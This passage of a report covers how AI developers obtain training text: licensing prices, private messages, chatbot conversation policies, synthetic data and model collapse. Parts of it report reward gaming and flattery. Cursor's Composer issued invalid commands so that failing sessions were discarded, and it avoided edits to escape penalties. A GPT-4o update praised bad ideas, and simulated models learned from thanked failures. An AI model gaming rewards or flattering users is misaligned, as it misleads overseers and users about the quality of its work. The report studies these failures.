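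The settlement gives a rough price for text:

$3,000 ÷ 125,000 tokens = 2.4 cents per token

At that price, a trillion tokens would cost $24 billion. But the $3,000 is compensation for piracy, and it reflects what both sides expected from a trial more than what the text was worth for training.

Scanning used books is far cheaper. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars buying and cutting up millions of books, according to beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan*, so each book cost very roughly $10. The table compares this cost with other ways of getting text. The last row assumes a writer who earns $30,000 a year and writes 1,000 words a day for 250 days a year.

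| Source of text | Price | Cents per token | Cost of a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used books, scanned | about $10 a book | 0.008 | $80 million |
| Reddit licence | $60 million for a year's access | 0.008 | $80 million a year |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,000 a book | 2.4 | $24 billion |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 a book for three years | 4 | $40 billion |
| Newly commissioned writing | $30,000 a year per writer | 10 | $96 billion |

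A licensed book costs about 500 times as much as a scanned one. While Alsup's ruling stands, an American developer has little financial reason to license a book it can buy second-hand, and the author earns nothing from that sale.

Compute costs even less. DeepSeek estimated that pretraining its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens cost about $5.3 million, or $360,000 per trillion. At the settlement price, the text would have cost over 60,000 times as much as the compute. Developers can therefore afford such prices only for small amounts of especially useful text. A trillion new tokens would add 1% to the usable stock, delaying exhaustion by four days if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, or seven days if they grow 1.7-fold.

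### Paying for each visit

Negotiating with every website would take too long, so several companies have tried to automate licensing. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl system, introduced in July 2025, relies on an old but rarely used web response, "402 Payment Required". When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server sends this response with a price. If the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the crawler's operator and passes the money to the site.

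Owners can also publish their terms in a form that programs can read. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit, Yahoo and others backed in 2025, lets a robots.txt file point to a licence. The licence may allow free use, require credit, or set a fee for each crawl or each answer that draws on the page. Neither system can make a developer pay if the developer already has a copy or hides its crawler's identity.

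There is little public evidence that developers pay such fees for training data. The clearest example of a company paying is for text used in AI answers. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take out a collective licence covering many publishers. The payments depend on how much of a publisher's text an AI product uses and whether it credits the publisher. Publishers are also trying to agree on common terms. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) describes one group working on standards for such deals.

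### Commissioning new text

A developer could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 million people could write 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about 88 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the whole usable stock. Paying each person $30,000 would cost $300 billion, or 0.3 cents a token, which is less than the settlement price.

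The estimate of output is too optimistic, though. Each person would have to write 7 million words a year, which over 2,000 working hours is 58 words a minute. A good typist can type that fast, but would have no time to think. At 1,000 finished words a day, the same 10 million people would produce only 3 trillion tokens a year for $300 billion. Some would probably use a chatbot to write the text. When Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid online workers to summarise texts in 2023, they estimated that 33 to 46% had used a language model.

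The existing market is for expert writing in small amounts. Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult problems, model answers and grading guides, mostly for the later stages of training. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. If they write 500 words an hour, this spending buys about 4 billion tokens a year at 14 cents each. That would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining dataset, but it is many times the amount of human-written text used to start DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training.

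### Who gains from payment

Critics say licensing favours rich developers. Meta can easily pay $50 million a year for one publisher's news, but a university can't. Licences also usually forbid developers to redistribute the text, which keeps it out of open datasets such as FineWeb. Negotiation adds a further cost, which Anthropic argued in *Bartz* would exceed the benefit of a licence. Buying and scanning books avoids negotiation, but only a well-funded company can do this for millions of books.

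The argument for payment is that people will write less if nobody pays them. A chatbot that summarises an article takes readers away from the publisher that paid for the reporting. A licence worth $50 million a year would pay for 500 journalists at $100,000 each, but such deals are rare. Scott Purcell, a co-founder of the Australian publisher Man of Many, told AdNews (*AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry*, 2026) that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is an exception and that licensing will not save publishers.

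The money also does not always reach the writers. HarperCollins offered authors half of each $5,000 payment, but Reddit's users get nothing from its licences. Textbook authors have complained to the court about how they and their publishers divide the Anthropic settlement (Albanese, 2026, *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process*). The form of payment also matters, because a fee for an archive rewards existing text, whereas a fee for each use in an answer gives publishers a reason to keep reporting on new events.

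## Private text and conversations with AI products

People write far more in messages, emails and office documents than they publish. Most AI developers can't access this text, but a company that runs a social network or a chatbot can read much of what its users type.

### How much private text exists

In an appendix to their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text social platforms, messaging apps and emails contain. Several of their results do not follow from their inputs. For Facebook, they assumed that 3 billion users each write one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens a month. This gives

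3 billion × (60 + 5 × 26) × 12 ≈ 6.8 trillion tokens a year

and not the 10 trillion they printed. The table repeats the calculation for their other platforms, using 12 tokens for an Instagram post, the middle of their range.

| Platform | Published tokens a year | Recalculated | Years | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 10 trillion | 6.8 trillion | 10 | 68 trillion |
| Instagram | 0.8 trillion | 0.4 trillion | 10 | 4 trillion |
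| Twitter | 1.5 trillion | 1.0 trillion | 12 | 12 trillion |
| Reddit | 75 billion | 5 billion | 7 | 0.03 trillion |

The inputs to the Reddit estimate are probably wrong, but the published result is roughly right. At the stated 500,000 comments a day, Reddit would have needed almost 90 years to collect the 16 billion comments it reported in 2024. Reddit's own counts, with the same average lengths, give about 0.4 trillion tokens, which is not far from the published 0.6 trillion.

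The group estimated the total by dividing each of the four platforms' text by its share of web traffic and taking the geometric mean of the results, which was 760 trillion tokens. With the recalculated figures and Reddit's own counts, the mean is about 450 trillion. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the method assumes that every website has the same amount of text per visit, and the four published results range from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion. The platforms themselves hold only about 85 trillion tokens.

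Messaging apps probably hold more. Meta's apps carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and the average message in a sample from WhatsApp had 5.66 words. At 0.8 words per token that is 7.1 tokens, but the paper gives 4.5, apparently because someone multiplied by 0.8 instead of dividing. The corrected total is

100 billion × 7.1 × 365 ≈ 260 trillion tokens a year

compared with the published 165 trillion.

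The estimate for email is larger still, at 625 trillion tokens a year. It assumes that a tenth of the roughly 100 trillion emails people receive each year are unique and that these average 50 words. Villalobos and colleagues compare this one-year figure with the total stock on closed platforms, although ten years of email at that rate would exceed 6,000 trillion tokens. The assumed tenth looks too high, because internet users, including children, would have to write more than five original emails a day on average.

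### Company documents and the 180 zettabytes

Some estimates of private data are much larger. In *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for using private data without handing it over, puts the data that AI has not yet used at more than 180 zettabytes, or 99.99% of all data. If all 8 billion people each wrote 1,000 words a day, they would take about 12 million years to write 180 zettabytes of text, so nearly all of this data must be something else, such as video, sensor readings and backup copies.

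Office work produces less text. If 500 million people each write 500 words a day at work besides their emails, for 250 days a year, they produce 78 trillion tokens a year, though the number of people and the words per day are both guesses. One known case suggests that a single company holds little text. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a model on 363 billion tokens of financial text, but most of that came from the web, and only about 5 billion tokens were Bloomberg's own writing. A developer would need 20,000 archives of that size to collect 100 trillion tokens.

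The next table adds ten years of each kind of private text to the 510 trillion raw tokens of the indexed web. It assumes, unrealistically, that developers could obtain all the private text and that filters would keep the same share of it as they do of web pages.

| Private text | Tokens before filtering | Delay at 2.4-fold growth | Delay at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social platforms | 450 trillion | 0.7 years | 1.2 years |
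| Company documents | 780 trillion | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Messages | 2,600 trillion | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| Emails | 6,250 trillion | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| All of these | about 10,000 trillion | 3.5 years | 5.7 years |

Even using all private text, which is about 20 times as large as the indexed web, would postpone exhaustion by only a few years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that text from platforms and messages would add about a year and a half, and doubted that developers could use most of it.

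### Why developers can use so little of it

No developer has all this text. Meta has Facebook posts, Google and Microsoft have most people's emails, and hospitals and banks keep their own records. These companies compete with each other, and many would face lawsuits if they shared what their customers had written.

Most messages are encrypted so that even the company that delivers them cannot read them. WhatsApp encrypts each message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so Meta has no readable copy to train on.

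Email providers can read their users' emails, but European privacy law requires a legal basis for using personal data, and an email contains personal data about at least two people. The recipient may have agreed to the provider's terms when the sender has not. Google said in November 2025 that it did not train its Gemini models on the contents of Gmail.

Much private text would also be poor training data. Most emails are newsletters, advertisements and receipts that differ only in a name or an amount. A seven-token message about being late for dinner makes sense only to someone who knows the plans, and a model learns less from a thousand such messages than from one encyclopaedia article of the same total length.

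### Social networks that train on their users' posts

Public posts are easier to use, and Meta has used them for years. In September 2024 it told an Australian Senate inquiry that it had trained on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007. Australians could not opt out.

In Europe, Meta postponed the same plan in June 2024 at the Irish privacy regulator's request and went ahead on 27 May 2025. Four days earlier, a Cologne court had refused a German consumer organisation's request for an injunction. The court accepted legitimate interest, one of the legal bases in European privacy law, as grounds for the training, partly because the posts were already public and users could object. The proceeding was urgent and the court examined the facts only to a limited extent, so the ruling does not settle the question for all of Europe. Brazil's regulator banned the practice in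 July 2024 and lifted the ban within two months, after Meta agreed to inform users and let them object.

Other networks have had similar disputes. In August 2024 X promised an Irish court that it would not train its Grok model on posts it had collected from European users that summer. LinkedIn began training on its members' data in the US in 2024 and in Europe in November 2025, but lets members opt out.

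Facebook and Instagram hold about 73 trillion raw tokens by the recalculated figures. If all of this were public and as useful as web text, it would delay the exhaustion date for Meta, but not for other developers, by eight weeks at 2.4-fold growth or three months at 1.7-fold.

### Training without collecting the text

Engineers have two main methods for learning from text that should stay private, and often combine them. One is federated learning, in which each phone trains a copy of a model on the text it holds and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A server averages the changes from many phones and sends out the improved model. Google has used this since 2017 to improve word suggestions in its phone keyboard. But the keyboard's models are tiny, while a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, which is more than the total storage of many phones.

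The changes themselves can reveal what someone typed, and so can the finished model. Differential privacy limits this risk. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(M(X) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(X′) ∈ S) + δ

In words, adding or removing one example can hardly change the probability of getting a particular model, so nobody can learn much about that example by studying the model. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. To provide this protection, the training algorithm calculates the parameter changes for each example separately, shrinks any that exceed a fixed size, sums them and adds random noise.

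The noise makes the model worse. Google's VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model released in September 2025, was the largest open model trained this way from the start. Google estimated that, with an ε of 2, it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also covers only single passages of 1,024 tokens, so the model can still learn a secret that appears in hundreds of emails.

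A developer can reduce the drawbacks of the private method by pretraining on public text as usual and using the private method only for a short final stage. This makes sense for hospital records or a keyboard app, but it does not replace trillions of tokens of missing pretraining text.

### How much people write to chatbots

Chatbot companies do not face the problem of obtaining private text, since users send it to them. According to OpenMined, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, who sent about 2.5 billion prompts a day. The length of a prompt varies by source. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with various models, a prompt averages about 70 tokens and a reply 215. In WildChat, a similar collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the averages are about 300 and 440. At the shorter length, users write

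2.5 billion × 365 × 70 ≈ 64 trillion tokens a year

| Written by | With LMSYS-Chat-1M lengths | With WildChat lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 64 trillion tokens a year | 270 trillion |
| ChatGPT | 200 trillion | 400 trillion |

The lower figure for users is probably closer to what they write themselves, because a few very long messages raise WildChat's average and many of those must contain pasted documents. Usage has grown since mid-2025.

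If a filter kept a fifth of the 64 trillion tokens, the same share as for web pages, OpenAI would gain 13 trillion usable tokens a year, nearly as much as all the world's books contain. One year of this text would delay the date when OpenAI runs out of data by seven weeks if datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, or 12 weeks if they grow 1.7-fold. The real gain is smaller because some users opt out, others are business customers, and many people ask for the same things.

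Usage figures for coding tools are even less reliable as a measure of human writing. *The Pulse*, a Pragmatic Engineer newsletter article about the coding tool Cursor, reports that coding agents read about ten tokens for every token they write. Most of what they read is existing code, and an agent may read the same file many times in one session.

### Who trains on conversations

*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots now train on consumers' conversations by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the products that collect these conversations.

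| Product | Current policy for consumers | Start or latest change | How to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | trains by default | opt-out setting since April 2023 | a setting, or a request on OpenAI's privacy site |
| Claude | trains if the user allows it | August 2025 | a setting |
| Gemini | trains by default for adults | help pages checked November 2026 | turn off Keep Activity, or use Temporary Chat |
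| Google Search, Maps and Shopping | trains on users' histories | summer 2026 | a separate setting, announced 30 November 2026 |
| Meta AI in the EU | trains by default | May 2025 | an objection form |
| GitHub Copilot | trains by default | 24 April 2026 | a setting |

The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) reports that some users found ChatGPT's training setting switched back on after an app update or a change of plan. Opting out does not affect conversations OpenAI has already used for training.

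Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that the company would ask consumers for permission to train on their chats. It had not previously trained on these chats by default. If users agree, the company keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days. The policy covers the free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions in Claude Code, but not business, government or education customers.

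Google lets human reviewers read some Gemini chats and keeps those chats for up to three years, according to *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), a summary of Google's help pages. With Keep Activity off, Google keeps a chat for 72 hours and does not train on it unless the user sends feedback.

Google caused more anger when it extended training to people's histories in Search, Maps, Translate and other services. Users who refused also lost their search history. Smalley (2026), in *Google to stop blocking search history*, reports that Google will now let users refuse training and still keep their search history, but it named only Search, Maps and Shopping as examples, so the new setting may not cover every service.

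GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) allows the company to train on any private code that Copilot processes while the programmer is working, though Copilot's business customers are exempt. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest". Cursor users can prevent training by turning on a privacy mode.

Developers nearly always exempt business customers' data from training, although these customers probably have the specialist documents that developers would most like to train on. Companies increasingly let models search their documents, which gives developers revenue but no training text.

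### Learning from what users do next

A developer can add conversations to its training data as ordinary text, or ask users to rate replies with a thumbs up or down. But most users never rate anything, and what they do after a reply is often more informative than a rating. They may correct the model, rephrase the request, or delete the code it wrote.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turned such follow-up messages into a training signal. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. The same model, shown the complaint in advance, would have given a lower probability to the extra words. For each token y_i of the reply, the training signal is

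A_i = log P(y_i | conversation, follow-up) − log P(y_i | conversation)

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The method needs neither ratings nor a second model.

The group trained four models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat:

| Test | Qwen3-4B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After |
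|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of replies) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (hard questions) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The two other models, both versions of Olmo 3, improved by at most 1.8 points on any test. These gains are small, but at WildChat's average lengths, the roughly 50,000 exchanges contain under 40 million tokens, about a millionth of a current pretraining dataset. Conversations may therefore be much more useful for correcting a model's behaviour than their token count suggests.

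Results from other experiments are less consistent. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports improvements from training on users' feedback and conversation histories. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback helped a model with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Companies without millions of users have to buy such data. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $420) for one record of real user behaviour.

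### Accepted and rejected code

Coding tools produce clearer signals than conversations, because the software records whether a programmer accepts a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

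0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor releases a new version, collects users' reactions for up to two hours, and trains again. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model mainly learned when to stay out of the way.

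Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens from live sessions. In a controlled comparison with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

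Composer also learned to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded sessions with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

GitHub ran into a simpler version of this problem with Copilot. The company's *The road to better completions* explains that optimising for the acceptance rate could favour short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. GitHub now also measures how many of the accepted characters remain in the code.

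Even with a good measure, some recorded sessions are poor training examples. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that engineers tried using fixed rules to select training examples from recordings of programmers' work. The rules admitted poor edits and excluded useful ones, so the team had a language model judge each example. The first stage of training used only 17,454 examples, and the second used 65,914. Without changing the model, the team also changed the software to stop showing ignored suggestions again, which cut dismissed suggestions by 22%. Users' reactions therefore depend on the program around the model as well as on the quality of the model's suggestions.

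### Secrets and flattery

Models sometimes repeat their training text word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of them came from the training data. Some contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses. GPT-2's training data came from public web pages, but a model trained on private conversations could reveal a diagnosis or a password in the same way. Developers can remove names and numbers and delete repeated passages, which models memorise most easily, but filtering cannot remove every secret.

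Training on users' approval can also teach a model to flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because the model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

Politeness causes a similar problem. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated small models that worked for a user by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. In one set of experiments, set in an online shop, the simulated user could see whether the purchase was right. A program that judged success from the user's words counted polite resignation as approval, and three of five models collapsed. With a more careful version of the program, four of five stayed close to the best possible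 result for two weeks but had declined noticeably by day 60.

In a second setting, simulated customers could not see whether the model had completed their request. The program read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. Kongsilp used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and no real people, so the exact rates may not carry over to commercial chatbots. But real users often can't tell whether a chatbot's answer is right either. Someone who asks about a legal deadline or a drug dose, for example, may thank the chatbot for a wrong answer.

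## Whether a shortage of human text stops pretraining

The data wall is the claim that pretraining will stop improving models once human text runs short. The argument for it has three premises:

- Pretraining lowers the loss only if developers keep adding data.
- People have written a finite amount of text, and datasets grow faster than people write.
- Every substitute for human text is worse.

Whether models keep improving after human text runs out depends on how good the substitutes are, and on whether developers can lower the loss without more data.

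### Who expected a wall

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the best-known version of the argument at a conference in December 2024. He said the field had reached "peak data", compared data to a fossil fuel because there is only one internet, and predicted that pretraining in its current form would end. In a November 2025 interview, he still called data finite, but said the ways forward included reinforcement learning and a different kind of pretraining.

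Elon Musk went further in January 2025, saying that developers had used up practically all human knowledge during 2024. No disclosed dataset supports this. The largest from 2024 had 18 trillion tokens, while the indexed web has about 100 trillion usable unique tokens. Musk expected synthetic data to fill the gap, and in June 2025 he proposed having xAI's Grok model rewrite the whole corpus of human knowledge, then training on the result.

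Others thought a lack of data was unlikely to stall progress. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance at about 10%. Epoch AI expected from the start that developers would find substitutes for human text. By 2025 it thought the case for synthetic data had become stronger, because reasoning models learn from solutions they generate themselves.

### Rewriting web pages

The simplest way to make synthetic text is to have a model rewrite a web page in another form, such as an encyclopaedia article or questions and answers. Because the page supplies the facts, a small model is good enough. Pratyush Maini and colleagues showed in 2024 that mixing such rewrites with the original pages made pretraining about three times as fast. Nvidia used the method for its Nemotron-CC dataset, in which about 1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens are synthetic.

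A rewrite contains no new facts, so one might expect it to be worth no more than reading the original again. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, tested this with an early version of that model. It trained the model on the same body of factual text in three ways and then asked it short factual questions from a test called SimpleQA:

| Text used | Epochs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The original | 10 | 23.8% |
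| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten different rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

The human source was the same each time, so the improvement must come from the rewriting. A model that sees one sentence ten times can memorise its wording, but a model that sees the same fact in ten different sentences has to learn what they have in common. Moonshot was still cautious with the method and rewrote each collection at most twice for the final training run.

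The largest published gains come from BeyondWeb, a method for rewriting web pages in many styles and formats that the company DatologyAI described in 2025. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb data matched the test scores it reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset. Training was 7.7 times faster than with RedPajama and 2.7 times faster than with the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. DatologyAI sells data curation to model developers, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The comparison with RedPajama also overstates the benefit of rewriting, because strict filtering alone would have helped too.

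Training speed is also different from saving text. BeyondWeb measures how few tokens a model has to read, which is useful to a developer with plenty of web pages. A developer that has run out of pages needs to know how much more it can get from the ones it has, and that number can be very different.

### Linking documents

Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, a method that Zitong Yang and colleagues published in September 2025, addresses the shortage directly. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as if they had nothing to do with one another, although an article about espresso machines and a review of a café overlap a good deal. The method uses these connections in three steps:

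1. A program finds pairs of documents with related content.
2. The developer trains the model to write the second document of a pair when it is given the first, so that it learns P(second document | first document).
3. The model reads each document in the collection and writes new ones related to it, which then join the training data.

The model that writes the new documents was trained only on the same collection, so knowledge from a stronger model cannot explain the results. That explanation is hard to rule out in most other studies.

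Yang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. They compared adding synthetic documents with repeating the same text and with an ideal case with 20 times as much unique text. The synthetic documents gave as much as 60% of the improvement from the additional human text.

This gain is modest because repetition already provided most of the value of fresh text. Under the formula for effective data, 20 epochs of repeated text are worth about 12 epochs of fresh text. If scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of text, closing 60% of the gap between 12 and 20 raises the value to about 16, so the synthetic documents made the text worth roughly 1.4 times as much as repetition did.

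Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues measured this value more carefully in a 2026 study. They trained small models on a fixed amount of web text and up to 32 rewrites of every page, choosing the best mixture and number of epochs each time. The rewrites helped as much as having 1.48 times as much web text, and the gain had nearly levelled off by 32 rewrites. When they joined all the rewrites of a page into one long document, the factor rose to 1.80. The longer documents helped most with predictions that depend on text much earlier in the passage.

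| Method | Human text worth | Delay at 2.4-fold growth | Delay at 1.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked documents (rough estimate) | 1.4 times as much | 5 months | 8 months |
| 32 separate rewrites | 1.48 times | 5 months | 9 months |
| 32 rewrites joined together | 1.80 times | 8 months | 13 months |

These gains are in addition to those from repetition, since the comparison models had already been trained on the text the best number of times. Compute would not prevent a developer from trying this on the whole web. Having an 8-billion-parameter model write 32 versions of 100 trillion tokens would take about 5×10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Training a model with 49 billion active parameters on the result would take about 10^27 FLOP, twice the Grok 4 estimate. But nobody knows whether the factor of 1.80 would hold at that scale.

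### Problems that a program can check

Rewriting and linking only rearrange what people have already written. To get something new, a developer needs a source of information outside the text, such as a program that checks answers. Such programs can run tests on code, compare the final number in a math problem with the correct answer, or verify every line of a formal proof.

In January 2024, Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems that was trained without any proofs written by people. A program drew about a billion random diagrams and worked out what followed from each, which gave 100 million different theorems with proofs. The developers trained a small language model on these alone. Together with a program that draws logical conclusions, the model solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads.

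AlphaGeometry could only do geometry. A checker can verify a proof, but it can't supply facts such as what a town council decided last week or how a disease usually begins. Microsoft ran into this limit with phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024. Synthetic text made up 40% of its 10 trillion training tokens, and rewritten web pages another 15%. In earlier trials, models trained mostly on synthetic text had done well on reasoning but badly on factual questions, so the team kept ordinary web pages and books in the mixture.

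The mixture matters for rewritten text too. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on different combinations of web text and synthetic text. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary web pages. But when rewrites made up a third of the data, models with large training budgets reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as with web text alone. Training only on textbooks that a model had written from scratch gave clearly worse results in many subjects. The evidence therefore contradicts the premise that every substitute is worse, provided the substitute is mixed with human text. It gives much less reason to think that synthetic text could replace human text altogether.

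### Model collapse

Training only on synthetic text can make models steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated this for several generations. When they gave the ninth model a prompt about medieval church architecture, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

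Chance is enough to cause this, even if each model copies the previous one's habits faithfully. Suppose that one document in a million mentions a certain rare disease, and that a model trained on those documents mentions it equally often. If the model writes a million new documents, the probability that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

If the text a model generates never mentions a rare disease, the next model trained only on that text never learns that the disease exists, and neither does any later one. Common subjects remain, so the text becomes narrower with every generation. The models also make mistakes, which their successors learn as if they were facts.

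Human text prevents most of the damage because it brings the rare subjects back each time. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, the models deteriorated only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out the effect for a simple statistical model, also in 2024. If each generation replaces the data of the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations n. If each generation adds its output to all the earlier data, the error is

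error after n generations = error of the first × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

If each new batch of text is added to the old data, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total. Its errors therefore shift the model 1/n as far as they would if the model were trained on that batch alone, and add 1/n² as much squared error. These 1/n² terms sum to less than 1.65, however many batches are added. Small language models trained on children's stories followed the same pattern. Their loss rose when new text replaced the old, but not when the old text was kept.

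Keeping the human text stops the error from growing, but more synthetic text may still not help. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in a theoretical model that if a fixed share of the data comes from a flawed source, enlarging the dataset eventually stops reducing the error, because systematic errors don't average out as random ones do. To keep benefiting from more synthetic text, a developer therefore has to check it and discard the bad examples, which is easiest for code and mathematics.

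Model collapse is a smaller danger in practice than experiments that repeatedly train models on their own output suggest. Developers still have their old crawls, nearly all of which people wrote, and even in a recent crawl only about a tenth of the English pages show significant signs of AI authorship. Kang and colleagues found no deterioration from training on one round of model-rewritten text, though some mixtures with model-written textbooks did show the pattern that the theory of collapse predicts.

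### Better data instead of more data

A larger model can learn more from the same text, so the premise that only more data lowers the loss is false as stated. Developers can also choose better text, which has mattered a great deal.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much of the progress in pretraining came from data. They collected a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe is everything about the model and its training except the text, such as the network's design and the way the learning rate changes. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, to Ultra-FineWeb, which a scoring program selected from a crawl of the web. They trained models with combinations of the recipes and datasets,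 using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests.

Over six years, better datasets reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. That averages about 1.5-fold a year from data and 1.24-fold from recipes. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other. Adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

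The newer datasets are far larger than OpenWebText, which has only about 9 billion tokens, but size can't explain much of the gain. A compute-optimal run of 10^19 FLOP uses

√(20 × 10^19 / 6) ≈ 5.8 billion tokens

so a model of this kind would not even have finished one pass through the 2019 dataset. It learned more from the 2025 dataset because the pages were better, not because there were more of them.

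A 12-fold saving in compute is equivalent to a √12-fold, or about 3.5-fold, increase in text. A model trained on the 2025 dataset does as well as one trained on 3.5 times as many tokens of the 2019 dataset. But a developer short of text can't multiply its stock by 3.5, because most of the improvement comes from discarding pages. DCLM-Baseline keeps 1.6% of the tokens in its source. A run of 6 billion tokens doesn't need the discarded pages, since plenty of good ones remain, but a run of 100 trillion tokens would.

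Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre pages as well as good ones. Mohri and colleagues' experiments with unfiltered text suggest the same. The tests may also favour the newer datasets, because they were mostly multiple-choice questions and some recent filters learn to pick pages that improve results on tests of this kind. The comparison also understates the value of the recipes, because many of them were useful mainly for making very large training runs possible, and a run of 10^19 FLOP is a ten-millionth of the size of a current one.

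Whether this kind of progress can continue is less certain. Patel and Han point out that a developer can improve a fixed collection of pages only so far, and that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data added little. They did not test synthetic data, and say they have no particular reason to expect a stall. They also mention the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI systems could take over much of the work of improving data, because choosing data largely involves training small models on different selections and comparing the results.

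### The loss of OpenAI's models

If pretraining hits a data wall, the loss should stop falling, but the leading companies rarely publish their models' loss. OpenAI did so in November 2026, when Pachocki released figures for its base models, which have been through pretraining only. All the figures give the loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, on the same collection of code, taken from OpenAI's own codebase and kept out of training.

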